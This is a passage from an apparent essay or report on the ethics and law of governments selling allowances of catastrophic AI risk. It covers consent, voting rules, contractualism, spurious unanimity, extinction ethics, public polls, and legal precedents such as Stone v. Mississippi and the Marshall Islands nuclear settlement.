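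That calculation is weaker than it looks, partly because the $8 million figure comes mainly from people's choices about risks to themselves, whereas this sale also puts their children at risk. Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, criticises a common method of measuring the figure, which infers it from people's past choices. Supporters regard the method as a tool of "vicarious governance", in which officials choose as the public would. Grüne-Yanoff sets three minimal conditions for this: sensitivity, fairness and hypothetical compromise. Even if the method met them for road safety, nobody has a record of ordinary people choosing how much extinction risk to accept.

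Extinction also fits badly into a system of exchange. A person who loses slightly from one factory usually gains from another, and over thousands of such risks most people benefit overall. Hansson himself warns that some extreme events, such as a nuclear war, can't be levelled out in this way. He is arguing against always maximising expected benefit, but the point applies equally to exchanges of risk. The system may be to everyone's advantage before the outcomes are known, but if extinction happens, nobody is left for the other exchanges to compensate.

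### Taking money for the danger

Roads are useful because people can drive on them, and road deaths are an unwanted side effect. A government that sells exposure to AI risk, however, may have no use for the buyer's project and want only the money. Suppose a foreign company offered to pay a government for permission to test an experimental aircraft over its capital. The residents would be in no more danger than if their own airline flew the same aircraft on a useful route, but many who would tolerate the airline's flights would object to the tests.

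Governments also collect royalties from dangerous mines and landing fees from airports, so the objection can't be to revenue alone. It depends on whether the government would allow the activity without the payment. People want metal and air travel, so a government has a reason to permit mines and airports even if it earns nothing from them. If the fee is the only reason to permit the test flights, it has to justify all of the danger, and it matters a great deal who receives it and who decided it was enough.

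Both questions depend on whether the government is an agent or a trustee. An agent follows instructions, as when a homeowner tells an estate agent to sell her house at a certain price. She can change her mind before the contract is signed, and she receives the proceeds. A trustee uses their own judgement for somebody else's benefit. For example, the trustee of a child's inheritance may sell the family house without asking the child, but must get a good price, spend the money on the child and take no secret commission.

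A government acting as an agent would need instructions from voters that covered this sale. Locke allows something similar for taxes, which he thinks need the consent of the majority, given directly or through elected representatives. If voters gave such instructions, the buyer could at least point to something citizens had actually agreed to, though whether a majority can consent on behalf of those who voted against is a separate problem.

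A trustee government could sell without instructions from its citizens. Locke's language favours this model, since he says that people place power in a legislature as a trust, for their own good. The proceeds would have to benefit the people at risk, and officials could not sell merely to get through the next election. Trustees may usually make risky investments, but a careful trustee spreads the money so that no single failure ruins the beneficiary, and a government cannot spread the risk to its country's survival in this way.

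A government can't combine the two roles by selling without asking, as a trustee may, and then claiming that the people agreed, though it would probably like to. If it acted as a trustee, it can claim at most that a responsible body judged the sale to be good for citizens. That might be enough to justify the sale, but the buyer couldn't cite citizens' consent in its defense if people later condemned the project.

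### What an autocracy's signature is worth

An autocracy's citizens can't instruct or dismiss their government, so it can't consent on their behalf as an agent would. MacLean treats consent as one of the differences between democratic and authoritarian government. An autocrat could still claim to act as a trustee, and Locke applies the duties of the trust to government "into whatsoever hands it is put". A ruler who sold the citizens' exposure at a good price and spent the money on clinics might serve them better than an elected government that wasted it.

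But he has little reason to do so. Locke thought elected assemblies fairly safe because their members go back to living under the laws they have made, whereas a permanent ruler comes to see his own interest as separate from the people's. Even though the ruler would die with everyone else in an extinction, his interest can still differ from theirs, because his share of the money can be far larger than his share of the danger. If he kept 1 percent of the $10 billion, he would receive $100 million for the same one-in-80,000 risk that earned an ordinary citizen at most $100. He would accept prices that almost none of his subjects would, and they could not stop him.

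An autocrat could still make a useful promise about his own government's conduct. A treaty requires states to keep their own developers within their allowances, and an autocracy can promise that as effectively as a democracy if inspectors have access to its data centres. It could also cancel its allowance without anyone's consent, because cancelling creates no danger for its citizens to accept.

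## Whether individual consents add up to consent to extinction

A government that asks its citizens before selling their exposure to catastrophic AI risk still needs a rule for combining millions of answers into one. Consent that a group gives through such a rule is aggregated consent. Under majority rule, a country can consent to a risk of extinction when 52 percent of voters accept it and 48 percent refuse, and the risk then falls on all of them.

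### How large a majority

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat choosing a voting rule as balancing two costs. The first is external cost, the harm a person expects from decisions that go against them. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and under unanimity it is zero, because nobody would knowingly let others harm them when they could prevent it.

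The second is the cost of reaching agreement. It is low when a proposal needs only a few supporters, since the others can replace anyone who asks too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because each voter then has a monopoly over their own consent, which everyone else needs, and can try to claim the whole gain from the deal. In the earlier example, a state of 100 million people sells its share of the world's permitted AI risk for $10 billion. If it needed every citizen's agreement, 1,000 people holding out for $10 million each would use up the entire price.

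A rational person designing a constitution would pick the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs. A simple formula (an illustration, not Buchanan and Tullock's own) shows how that rule changes with the size of the harm. Let *k* be the share of voters who must agree. Suppose the external cost is *E*(1 − *k*) and the cost of reaching agreement is *d*/(1 − *k*), which grows without limit as *k* approaches one. The sum is smallest when 1 − *k* = √(*d*/*E*). The best rule is then a bare majority if *E* is four times *d*, 90 percent if it is 100 times *d*, and 99 percent if it is 10,000 times *d*.

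Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm them. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of almost all the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a piece of land. Death is worse than a fall in property value, so a vote that could kill the losing side would seem to call for at least as much protection.

How much protection people need depends on how likely the harm is, though. At the usual $8 million per expected death, the $100 payment offsets a one-in-80,000 risk of death. Someone who accepted both figures would lose nothing by being outvoted and would have little reason to demand a 99 percent majority. But someone who put the risk at 1 percent would be getting $100 for a risk valued at $80,000. The case for near-unanimity is strong when the risk is large or when many people reasonably fear that it might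 be.

In a later chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that a proposal can win a unanimous vote without directly benefiting everyone, because the winners can pay the losers to agree. Such payments work for a smoking factory chimney, where the neighbours' losses are fairly modest, but they would work badly here. If one citizen in ten put the risk at 1 percent, paying each of them $80,000 would cost $800 billion, or eighty times the price of the allowance. Many people who weren't afraid would also claim to be so that they could collect the payment.

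The same chapter explains why people might unanimously agree in advance to let majorities decide. A person who doesn't know which side she will be on in future votes can expect to gain more from the votes she wins than she loses in the others, and she also avoids endless bargaining. This is a good argument for deciding most taxes and road schemes by majority, but it relies on a long series of votes, which extinction would end. Hansson's system of exchanged risks has the same gap.

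A unanimity rule also imposes outcomes on people who haven't agreed to them. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae 1975) argues that universal consent is logically unattainable, because a government's inaction is also a choice, and some people may not consent to it. If one voter blocks the sale, the other 99,999,999 each go without $100, which they never agreed to do. That may seem a small sum to give up to respect somebody's refusal to be endangered, but the same rule would let one voter block the treaty that set the cap, leaving everyone exposed to as much risk as developers chose to create. A veto therefore protects people only if they are safe when no agreement is reached.

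### A risk that each person has reason to accept

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. For example, if we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of strangers a mild headache, we should save Ann.

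This is harder to apply to risks, where nobody knows who will suffer the loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains and criticises the philosopher Johann Frick's answer, which is to judge each person's objection by their prospects before the outcome is known. On Frick's view, an objection to a one-in-1,000 chance of death is a thousandth as strong as an objection to certain death.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about a thousand children will probably die. Suppose we cared only about one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second 9.99, so we should give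 her the second. The same is true of every other child, so Frick concludes that we should give it to all of them. Whatever happens, we can tell each child, or the child's parents, that we did what was best for that child given what we knew.

A government selling its citizens' exposure to risk could try the same argument. A citizen with 40 years left to live loses, on average, a little over four hours of life to a one-in-80,000 risk of death. If she would rather have $100 than those four hours, and the same is true of everyone else in danger, then the government has done what each of them had reason to want. On this argument, it wouldn't need a vote as long as it was right about what people have reason to want.

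Rüger objects that Frick's method allows the kind of adding up that contractualists reject. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose between letting him shoot at the one weak box, which will kill the person inside, and letting him shoot at the 25 strong ones, where flying glass will leave each person with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under contractualism you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which. With death worth 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage then has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's method, you should now let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why not knowing who is in which box should make it acceptable to sacrifice a life to spare other people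 minor injuries.

This objection does not apply to extinction, because everyone would live or die together, and nobody would die so that others could keep the money. In this respect, Frick's argument is more convincing for a risk of extinction than for a vaccine that kills a thousand children and benefits the rest.

A much more damaging objection is that Frick's theory doesn't take the total loss of life into account. In another of his cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped and will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. Frick would save Jones because he has the strongest individual claim, even though the safety work would be expected to save two lives. With 1,000 other miners, it would be expected to save twenty, and Frick concedes that his theory "goes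 too far" in still favoring Jones. The theory therefore needs an additional principle that considers the total number of deaths.

Extinction makes the problem far worse. Suppose a sum of money could either save Jones from certain death or remove a one-in-80,000 risk of human extinction. On Frick's theory, each person's objection to that risk is only 1/80,000 as strong as Jones's objection to dying, and it doesn't become stronger because eight billion people share it. The theory on its own therefore implies that we should save Jones and leave the extinction risk in place, with 100,000 expected deaths. It can still explain what a government owes each citizen, but it can't be the only test of whether a risk of extinction is acceptable. Rüger doubts that the theory is worth much if other principles have to correct it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

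Other contractualists would change how the theory treats uncertainty. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes discounting people's objections only for objective chance, not for ignorance. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a system's design may already settle whether it will kill everyone, in which case the one in 80,000 figure reflects only its developers' ignorance. If the design is in fact lethal, Steuwer's view would seem to give everyone the full objection of someone facing certain death. Suikkanen would count both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under.

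Frick's approach also has trouble with disasters that leave survivors. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) that it can't explain why the victims of a socially useful but risky practice should be compensated when the harm occurs. If a risk was acceptable to each person beforehand, a buyer could claim that it owed survivors nothing beyond the original $100. A selling state that wanted compensation for survivors would have to write it into the contract.

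### People who agree for conflicting reasons

Even if every citizen accepted the risk, they might do so because they disagreed about the facts. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015) criticizes the principle that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, anyone judging on the society's behalf should prefer it too.

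Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a rich and fast-changing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. Half of them despise the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The other half love that way of life and expect the bridge to change almost nothing except to make shopping a little easier. At least one group will be badly disappointed. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to build the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which two countries may both want to go to war because each is confident of winning.

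The following figures (not Mongin's) apply the idea to a dangerous AI project. The project goes ahead only if two citizens, A and B, both agree. Each gets the benefit if there is no catastrophe, and refusing is worth 0 to both.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benefit | 1 | 20 |
| Value of a catastrophe | −100 | −100 |
| Own estimate of the risk | 0% | 10% |
| Expected value on own estimate | 1 | 8 |
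| Expected value if the risk is 5% | −4.05 | 14 |

Both accept, but only because A is more optimistic than B. A cares little for the benefit but thinks a catastrophe is impossible, while B takes the danger seriously but wants the benefit badly. If both estimated the risk at 5 percent, halfway between their own estimates, A's expected value would be 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and A would refuse. A should refuse any risk above one in 101, or about 1 percent, whereas B should accept any risk up to one in six.

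Neither of them has to be irrational. Mongin assumes that people reason well from their own beliefs and values, and still finds that this kind of agreement is common. One remedy he considers is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also rank the probabilities and the outcomes the same way. This may be too lenient for AI. A and B both rank a catastrophe as the worst outcome and as less likely than a safe one, so they meet this condition. They differ only over how unlikely a catastrophe is, but that difference decides the answer.

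Mongin also shows that people can agree on a probability and still be wrong in a way that an outsider could detect. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and very few white ones, look at it in private, and put it back. An outsider then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Only someone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", because they will assume the other person drew a black one. If both answer "odd", the outsider can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even.

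Something similar could happen with an AI system that has two safeguards, either of which would be enough to prevent a disaster. One engineer knows that the first safeguard is broken but trusts the second, while another knows that the second is broken but trusts the first. Each sincerely reports that the risk is low, although their combined knowledge shows that neither safeguard works. A ballot records people's conclusions but not their evidence, so even a unanimous vote of experts could miss such a danger unless they had first shared what they knew.

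Opinions about the risk of extinction from AI differ so much that spurious agreement is likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, differ from those of specialists by a factor of about ten.

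A government could reply that voters are entitled to decide for their own reasons. A president is still the president even if one person voted for her expecting her to raise taxes and another expecting her to cut them. Mongin largely accepts this. He distinguishes the principle he attacks from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people, and he doubts that spurious agreement seriously threatens democratic sovereignty. So a referendum could give a government the authority to sell even if voters' reasons conflicted. But the result would be much weaker evidence that the sale was good for them, and after a catastrophe the buyer couldn't fairly tell A that A had accepted a 5 percent risk.

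A better ballot would separate people's values from their beliefs, so that nobody would be counted as accepting a danger merely because they had not believed in it. It could ask each voter for the highest risk they would accept in return for the payment. A would write 1 percent and B about 17 percent. The government could then sell only if independent assessors put the risk below a limit set by the votes, which would be the lowest answer under unanimity and the median under majority rule. Voters would still have to trust the assessors, and most people find it hard to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

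### People without a vote

Suppose that 25 million of the seller's 100 million citizens are under 18, 60 percent of the adults vote, and 52 percent of voters approve the sale. The 23.4 million people who approve it are fewer than a quarter of the citizens and about 0.3 percent of the people the project would endanger.

Of the people who didn't agree, the adults who voted against are in the best position, because they took part in the decision. But Buchanan and Tullock observe that majority rule makes the losing side accept actions it can't prevent or claim compensation for. Economists describe people who live downwind of a factory in the same way. A government could pay dissenters more than supporters, but everyone would then have a reason to vote no while hoping that the sale is approved.

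Children have the most to lose. A newborn who can expect to live for 80 years loses almost nine hours of expected life to a one-in-80,000 risk, while a 70-year-old with 15 years left loses less than two. Parents often make dangerous choices for their children, but they are expected to make them for the child's benefit, and a mother of four has no more votes than her childless neighbour. A country could give parents an extra vote for each child, or hold the children's share of the money in a fund until they are adults. The fund would ensure that the children were paid, but it wouldn't show that they had agreed to the risk.

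Foreigners make up 79 of every 80 people in danger, and for them the contractualist argument fails along with the democratic one. The government can tell its own citizens that the payment was worth the risk to each of them. A farmer in a country that sold nothing faces the same risk but receives no payment. He would have reason to accept the risk only if he could expect some other benefit, such as cheaper medicines from the buyer's project or the protection of a cap that would not exist without trade.

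The vote also excludes people born after it. About 130 million babies are born in the world each year, so more than a billion people will be born into the risk during the ten years the allowance covers. Nobody can say who they will be, but most of them will exist whether or not the state sells, and a catastrophe in the tenth year would kill them as children. If allowances were shorter, with a new vote each time, fewer people would be born during each one, but they still would have no say while they were young.

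### Deaths and the loss of the future

The people who would never be born because of extinction raise a different problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", according to The New York Review of Books.

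With a world population of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could have children, and humanity might continue for a very long time. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, extinction would prevent about 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-80,000 chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 1.25 billion future lives, compared with 100,000 expected deaths among people alive today. The state's $10 billion would come to $8 for each of those future lives.

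Nobody knows how long humanity will last or how good those lives would be, so the exact figure is unreliable. The same reasoning could favour the project if it had a good enough chance of preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise end humanity, because it might then protect more future lives than it endangered. Parfit's argument makes the stakes much larger, but it doesn't settle which choice is safer.

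Most people don't share his view, at least on first hearing. The Psychologist reports a study in which researchers asked 1,251 members of the British public about versions of the case. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the step from 80 percent to 100 percent was a greater difference than the step from none to 80 percent. Almost 80 percent of participants in the research still thought extinction would be bad. Those who disagreed with him may simply have been thinking about the people who would die.

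The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that, on a contractualist view, extinction doesn't wrong the trillions of people who are never born. Contractualists hold that to wrong someone is to treat them in a way they could reasonably reject. Somebody who never exists has no life that could go better or worse, and no position from which to reject anything. Extinction wrongs people who do exist, by killing them, causing them pain, or making them live knowing that everything they care about is ending. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out without anybody being wronged by the absence of later generations.

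In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and to Frick, who reached a similar conclusion. They question the assumption that merely possible people can't have moral claims, and suggest that such people may have a claim to exist. This would explain why causing extinction seems worse than causing the same number of deaths without ending humanity. It also has the awkward implication that a couple who stop at two children might owe a justification to the third child they could have had. A defender could say that the parents' own interests easily outweigh that child's claim, while a government that wants money for a stadium has no comparable justification.

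Parfit and Finneron-Burns can both be right, because he is asking how bad extinction would be and she is asking whom it would wrong. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other reasons not to end humanity. Those reasons are a serious obstacle to any sale that relies on consent, because a person who consents to a danger gives up only her own complaint about it. If the loss of the future is bad without wronging anyone in particular, no one's consent could remove the objection. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that possible people have claims, those people can't be asked for their consent. Either way, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive, all well informed and in agreement about the risk, would not answer Parfit's objection, and the sale would have to be defended by its effects on the future.

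### What the public has been asked

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters polled, 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and only about 2 percent did both.

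The headline overstates the figures. A voter who is struggling with rent and medical bills may leave AI out of her top two issues and still care whether she dies. She may also think no politician can do much about it. And people often tell pollsters that something is likely without acting as if they believed it. The poll doesn't show that a quarter of Americans accept the risk, and a government that treated their silence as consent would be relying on the weakest kind of tacit consent.

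Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to American abortion law, where polls gave little warning of how sharply voters would turn against the Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If opinion about AI is equally unsettled, a referendum held in a quiet year might not reflect what the same voters would want after a serious accident. A contract could require a new vote after any major incident, but that would not help if the first one killed the voters.

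Some opponents of advanced AI already make public support a condition of building it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

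Requiring both conditions makes sense given Mongin's argument. If scientists largely agreed about the risk and the public believed them, voters would be much less likely to approve a project for reasons that contradicted each other. But the statement doesn't define "strong". A bare majority, two thirds and 90 percent could all qualify, and so could 70 percent support in rich countries alongside 30 percent in poor ones. The statement also doesn't mention payment. Some signatories might not count support that a government had bought at $100 a head.

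Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Their proposed treaty would start with only the United States and China on its governing council, and would allow sanctions against countries that were reluctant to join. The people of those countries would have no more say in the decision than the neighbours of a selling state. Imposing safety on people without their consent is easier to justify than imposing danger, but a ban also has drawbacks, and a patient waiting for a drug that AI might have discovered could reasonably object to it.

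These polls and surveys mostly measure how likely people think extinction is. A government considering a sale would need to know how much risk its citizens would accept and for what payment, which their estimates of the risk may not predict. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely may refuse any payment for making it likelier, while a more fearful neighbour with large debts may agree. American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in the countries most likely to sell. A useful survey would put the same offer to people in India, Nigeria and the United States, vary both the risk and the payment, and tell some of them that the project would go ahead whatever they answered. Comparing that group's answers with the others' would show how many people accept the danger and how many would take the money only because refusing wouldn't stop the project.

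## What law and past cases allow governments to sign away

Governments have signed agreements that settle claims for harm their people have already suffered, and others that license future dangers, as the sale of an AI risk allowance would. American courts have enforced settlements even when the victims objected, but they have let governments revoke licences that somebody had paid for.

### Powers that a legislature cannot sell

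In 1867 the Mississippi legislature gave a lottery company a 25-year charter. The company paid the state $5,000 at the start, $1,000 a year and half a percent of its ticket sales. Soon afterwards Mississippi adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and in 1874 the attorney general went to court to shut the company down. The company had met every term of its charter, and the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts.

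The company still lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Waite wrote that no legislature can bargain away public health or public morals, and that "the people themselves cannot do it, much less their servants". His reasoning was close to Locke's argument about delegation. The people entrust the power to govern to officials, who may use it as they see fit while in office but cannot sell the judgement of their successors. The charter was therefore only a permit, which the state could withdraw whenever the public good required, "whether it be paid for or not".

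The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Butchers' Union Co. v. Crescent City Co.* (1884). Louisiana had given one company the sole right to run slaughterhouses around New Orleans and later opened the trade to others. The Court held that a legislature cannot make an unchangeable contract on a matter of public health. It protected some ordinary business promises, such as a company's exclusive right to supply a city with gas, but the state kept its power to protect public safety.

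These rulings would not stop a government from selling an AI risk allowance. Mississippi could have let the lottery run for the full 25 years and kept the fees, but it could not give up its power to end the lottery sooner. Under the same rule, one government could sell an allowance and the next could cancel it. Buyers would pay less because of that risk. If the developer in the earlier example saw a one-in-four chance that the seller would cancel the allowance without a refund before the project began, it would offer about $7.5 billion instead of $10 billion.

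The power to cancel is also less useful against a sudden catastrophe than against lotteries, whose harm voters could see and then stop. If the sale were made under a treaty, the seller could not rely on a rule like Mississippi's, because a state generally can't cite its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The treaty itself would have to include the right to cancel.

A second American doctrine concerns property. In 1869 Illinois granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of lake bed under Chicago's harbour, and four years later it repealed the grant. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three in *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Illinois* (1892). The state owned the lake bed but held it in trust so that people could sail, trade and fish there. It therefore could not hand over the harbour, and it could dispose of a piece, for example to let a company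 build a wharf, only if this did not substantially impair the public's interest in the water.

A state with one eightieth of the permitted risk might argue that its share is more like a wharf than the whole harbour, but this argument has two problems. A wharf leaves the rest of the harbour open, while a project that used one eightieth of the permitted risk could still kill everyone. Also, 80 sellers could each make the same argument until together they had sold all of the permitted risk.

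Courts have mostly applied this public trust doctrine to water, shorelines and other natural resources, and extending it to a risk of death would be a large step. The doctrine also exists outside the United States. India's Supreme Court adopted a version in 1996, and India would hold more allowances than any other country if states divided them by population.

### What a state's consent excuses

The main rules on consent between states are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

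Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot later claim that the act wronged it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. A country that lets foreign airliners cross its territory has not agreed to military transports, and one that accepts foreign troops for five years has not agreed to let them stay longer. A selling state could therefore limit its consent to a named project and a fixed period, and a buyer that switched to a more dangerous design would lose the protection of that consent.

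The Commission's commentary requires a state to give its consent freely and clearly. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. The state must also have actually agreed; it isn't enough that it would have agreed if asked. This requirement does little for citizens, however, because authority to consent is mainly a question of which official may sign. An autocrat's signature can be as valid as an elected president's, even if nobody has consulted the people who would bear the danger.

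A state's consent excuses a wrong only towards that state. The Commission gives the example of the customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Germany had promised several countries that it would respect Austrian independence, so Austria's agreement could not have excused a breach towards the others. Likewise, one selling state's consent does not excuse the buyer towards the other countries, where 79 of every 80 endangered people live, unless those countries have accepted the risk by joining the treaty.

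Under Article 26, no state can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which international law permits no exception. The Commission lists the right of self-determination and the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture. One state therefore cannot permit another to commit genocide, even against the first state's own people.

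An AI project that might kill everyone would probably not breach any rule on this list. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, which a reckless developer does not have. Under the Commission's test, a ban on gambling with human survival would not belong on the list until states as a whole accepted it as a rule that allows no exceptions. There seems to be a good reason to adopt such a rule, because extinction would destroy everything the other rules protect.

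Article 48 lets countries outside the bargain object. When a state breaks an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, any other state may demand that it stop and may seek reparation for the victims. A country that has not been injured cannot claim compensation for itself. If the risk is extinction, only the demand to stop would be useful, and a country would have to make it before the catastrophe.

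The articles also separate consent given in advance from a waiver given after the harm, which falls under Article 45. A waiver has to be clear. When Australia argued that Nauru's leaders had given up their claim for the repair of land that phosphate mining had ruined, the International Court of Justice found no "clear and unequivocal waiver", and Australia later agreed to pay. A government can usually inspect the damage before it waives a claim, but when it sells an AI risk allowance, it has to set the price before anyone knows whether there will be any damage.

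### Duties to protect life at home and abroad

A government has duties to the people it puts in danger, even if no other state complains. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects the right to life. The independent experts who monitor it, the UN Human Rights Committee, adopted *General comment No. 36* on that right in 2018. *General comment No. 36* says that a state must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, and that it can violate the right even if nobody dies. A selling state therefore couldn't defend a reckless sale by pointing out that the project had turned out well.

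The duty requires states to take reasonable measures that don't impose disproportionate burdens on them, not to remove every risk. The Committee gives no figure for how much danger is too much, but the British nuclear limits described earlier offer a rough comparison. The example's world cap of one in 1,000 per decade comes to about one in 10,000 a year, the level above which the British regulator calls a risk of death unacceptable. The selling state's share alone is about one in 800,000 a year, which is close to the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. So a government could make its sale look tolerable by counting only its own share of a total that critics could call intolerable.

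A vote in parliament would not settle the matter, because the Committee says that a killing can be arbitrary even when national law authorises it, if it is unjust, unreasonable or disproportionate. The International Law Commission says that people cannot waive their rights under human rights treaties, although their free consent may affect how those rights apply. This is stricter than Feinberg's view that a person may waive the right to life on a particular occasion. The Commission's position suggests that even a unanimous referendum would not release a government from its duty to keep the danger reasonable.

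The Committee also extends the duty to foreigners. A state must regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on lives abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that the usual test had been whether a state controlled the person. The Committee instead asks whether the state controls their enjoyment of the right to life, a test that arguably covers many more people.

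Under this reading, the country that hosts an AI project has the heaviest duty. The selling state is less directly involved, since others decide how to build the system and whether to run it. The reading has the least force for China and the United States, where it matters most. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and the United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its own territory.

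Customary international law binds states whether or not they have ratified a particular treaty, and it includes a duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) applied this duty to climate change. The Court judged risk by probability and severity together, so states must take more care as either one rises, and even a small chance of enormous harm can require great care. States also cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.

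The Court also rejected the argument that a country escapes the duty because its own emissions may do little damage alone. The duty still applies because the emissions of all countries together cause significant harm, and states have to assess the cumulative effect of what they permit. Sellers of AI risk allowances would be tempted to make the same argument, since nearly all the danger comes from other countries' shares. On the Court's reasoning, this does not excuse a government's own share.

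The opinion may even cover giving permission, since the Court included granting licences to explore for fossil fuels in the conduct that could breach a state's duty. The breach is the state's failure to take proper care, not the emissions themselves. Selling an AI risk allowance without examining the buyer's project looks like a similar failure.

However, the Court accepted that a country that complies with the climate treaties probably also meets most of its customary duty. States that traded within an agreed AI cap could make the same defence, which would be strong if nearly every country had joined the treaty and the cap was strict.

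The opinion is advisory, and it concerns the environment. A lawyer would have to argue that the same duty covers software that kills people, perhaps by relying on an older rule the Court also cites, that no state may knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. To get compensation, a country would also have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and its loss. But it could establish that a state had broken its duty without proving any loss, which matters a great deal for a danger that countries have to stop before it does harm.

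### The Marshall Islands settlement

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a chain of Pacific atolls. Before the first test, an American officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave their home for the good of mankind. They left, expecting to return. They had no government that could refuse, since the United States occupied the islands and from 1947 ran them under a United Nations trusteeship that made it responsible for protecting the islanders.

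Fallout from the largest test, in March 1954, reached people on Rongelap and Utrik atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died within months. The United States paid Japan $2 million without admitting liability. Japan had a government to press its case, while the islanders waited decades for a comparable settlement.

In 1981 and 1982, about 5,000 islanders sued the United States in fourteen petitions, according to Harkins in *Juda v. United States*. Meanwhile, the new Marshallese government was negotiating independence. Its Compact of Free Association with the United States came with the two governments' *Section 177 Agreement*, which settled the nuclear claims. The United States would pay $150 million into a fund, and the Marshall Islands would accept this as full settlement of all its citizens' claims, "past, present and future". American courts would no longer hear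 such claims.

The fund was supposed to last forever while earning at least $18 million a year, which required a 12 percent return. Over 15 years, the people of Bikini were due $75 million, Enewetak $48.75 million, Rongelap $37.5 million and Utrik $22.5 million. Another $45.75 million would pay awards by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal. If returns fell short, the manager had to cover the difference from the fund itself.

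In 2001 the Tribunal awarded the people of Bikini about $563 million for the loss and contamination of their land. That was more than twelve times the sum set aside for all the Tribunal's awards, and they received less than 1 percent of what they were awarded.

About 58 percent of Marshallese voters approved the Compact in 1983. They were voting on independence, American aid and defence at the same time, so the result is weak evidence of whether they thought the nuclear settlement was fair. The people with the largest claims were also a small minority of the electorate.

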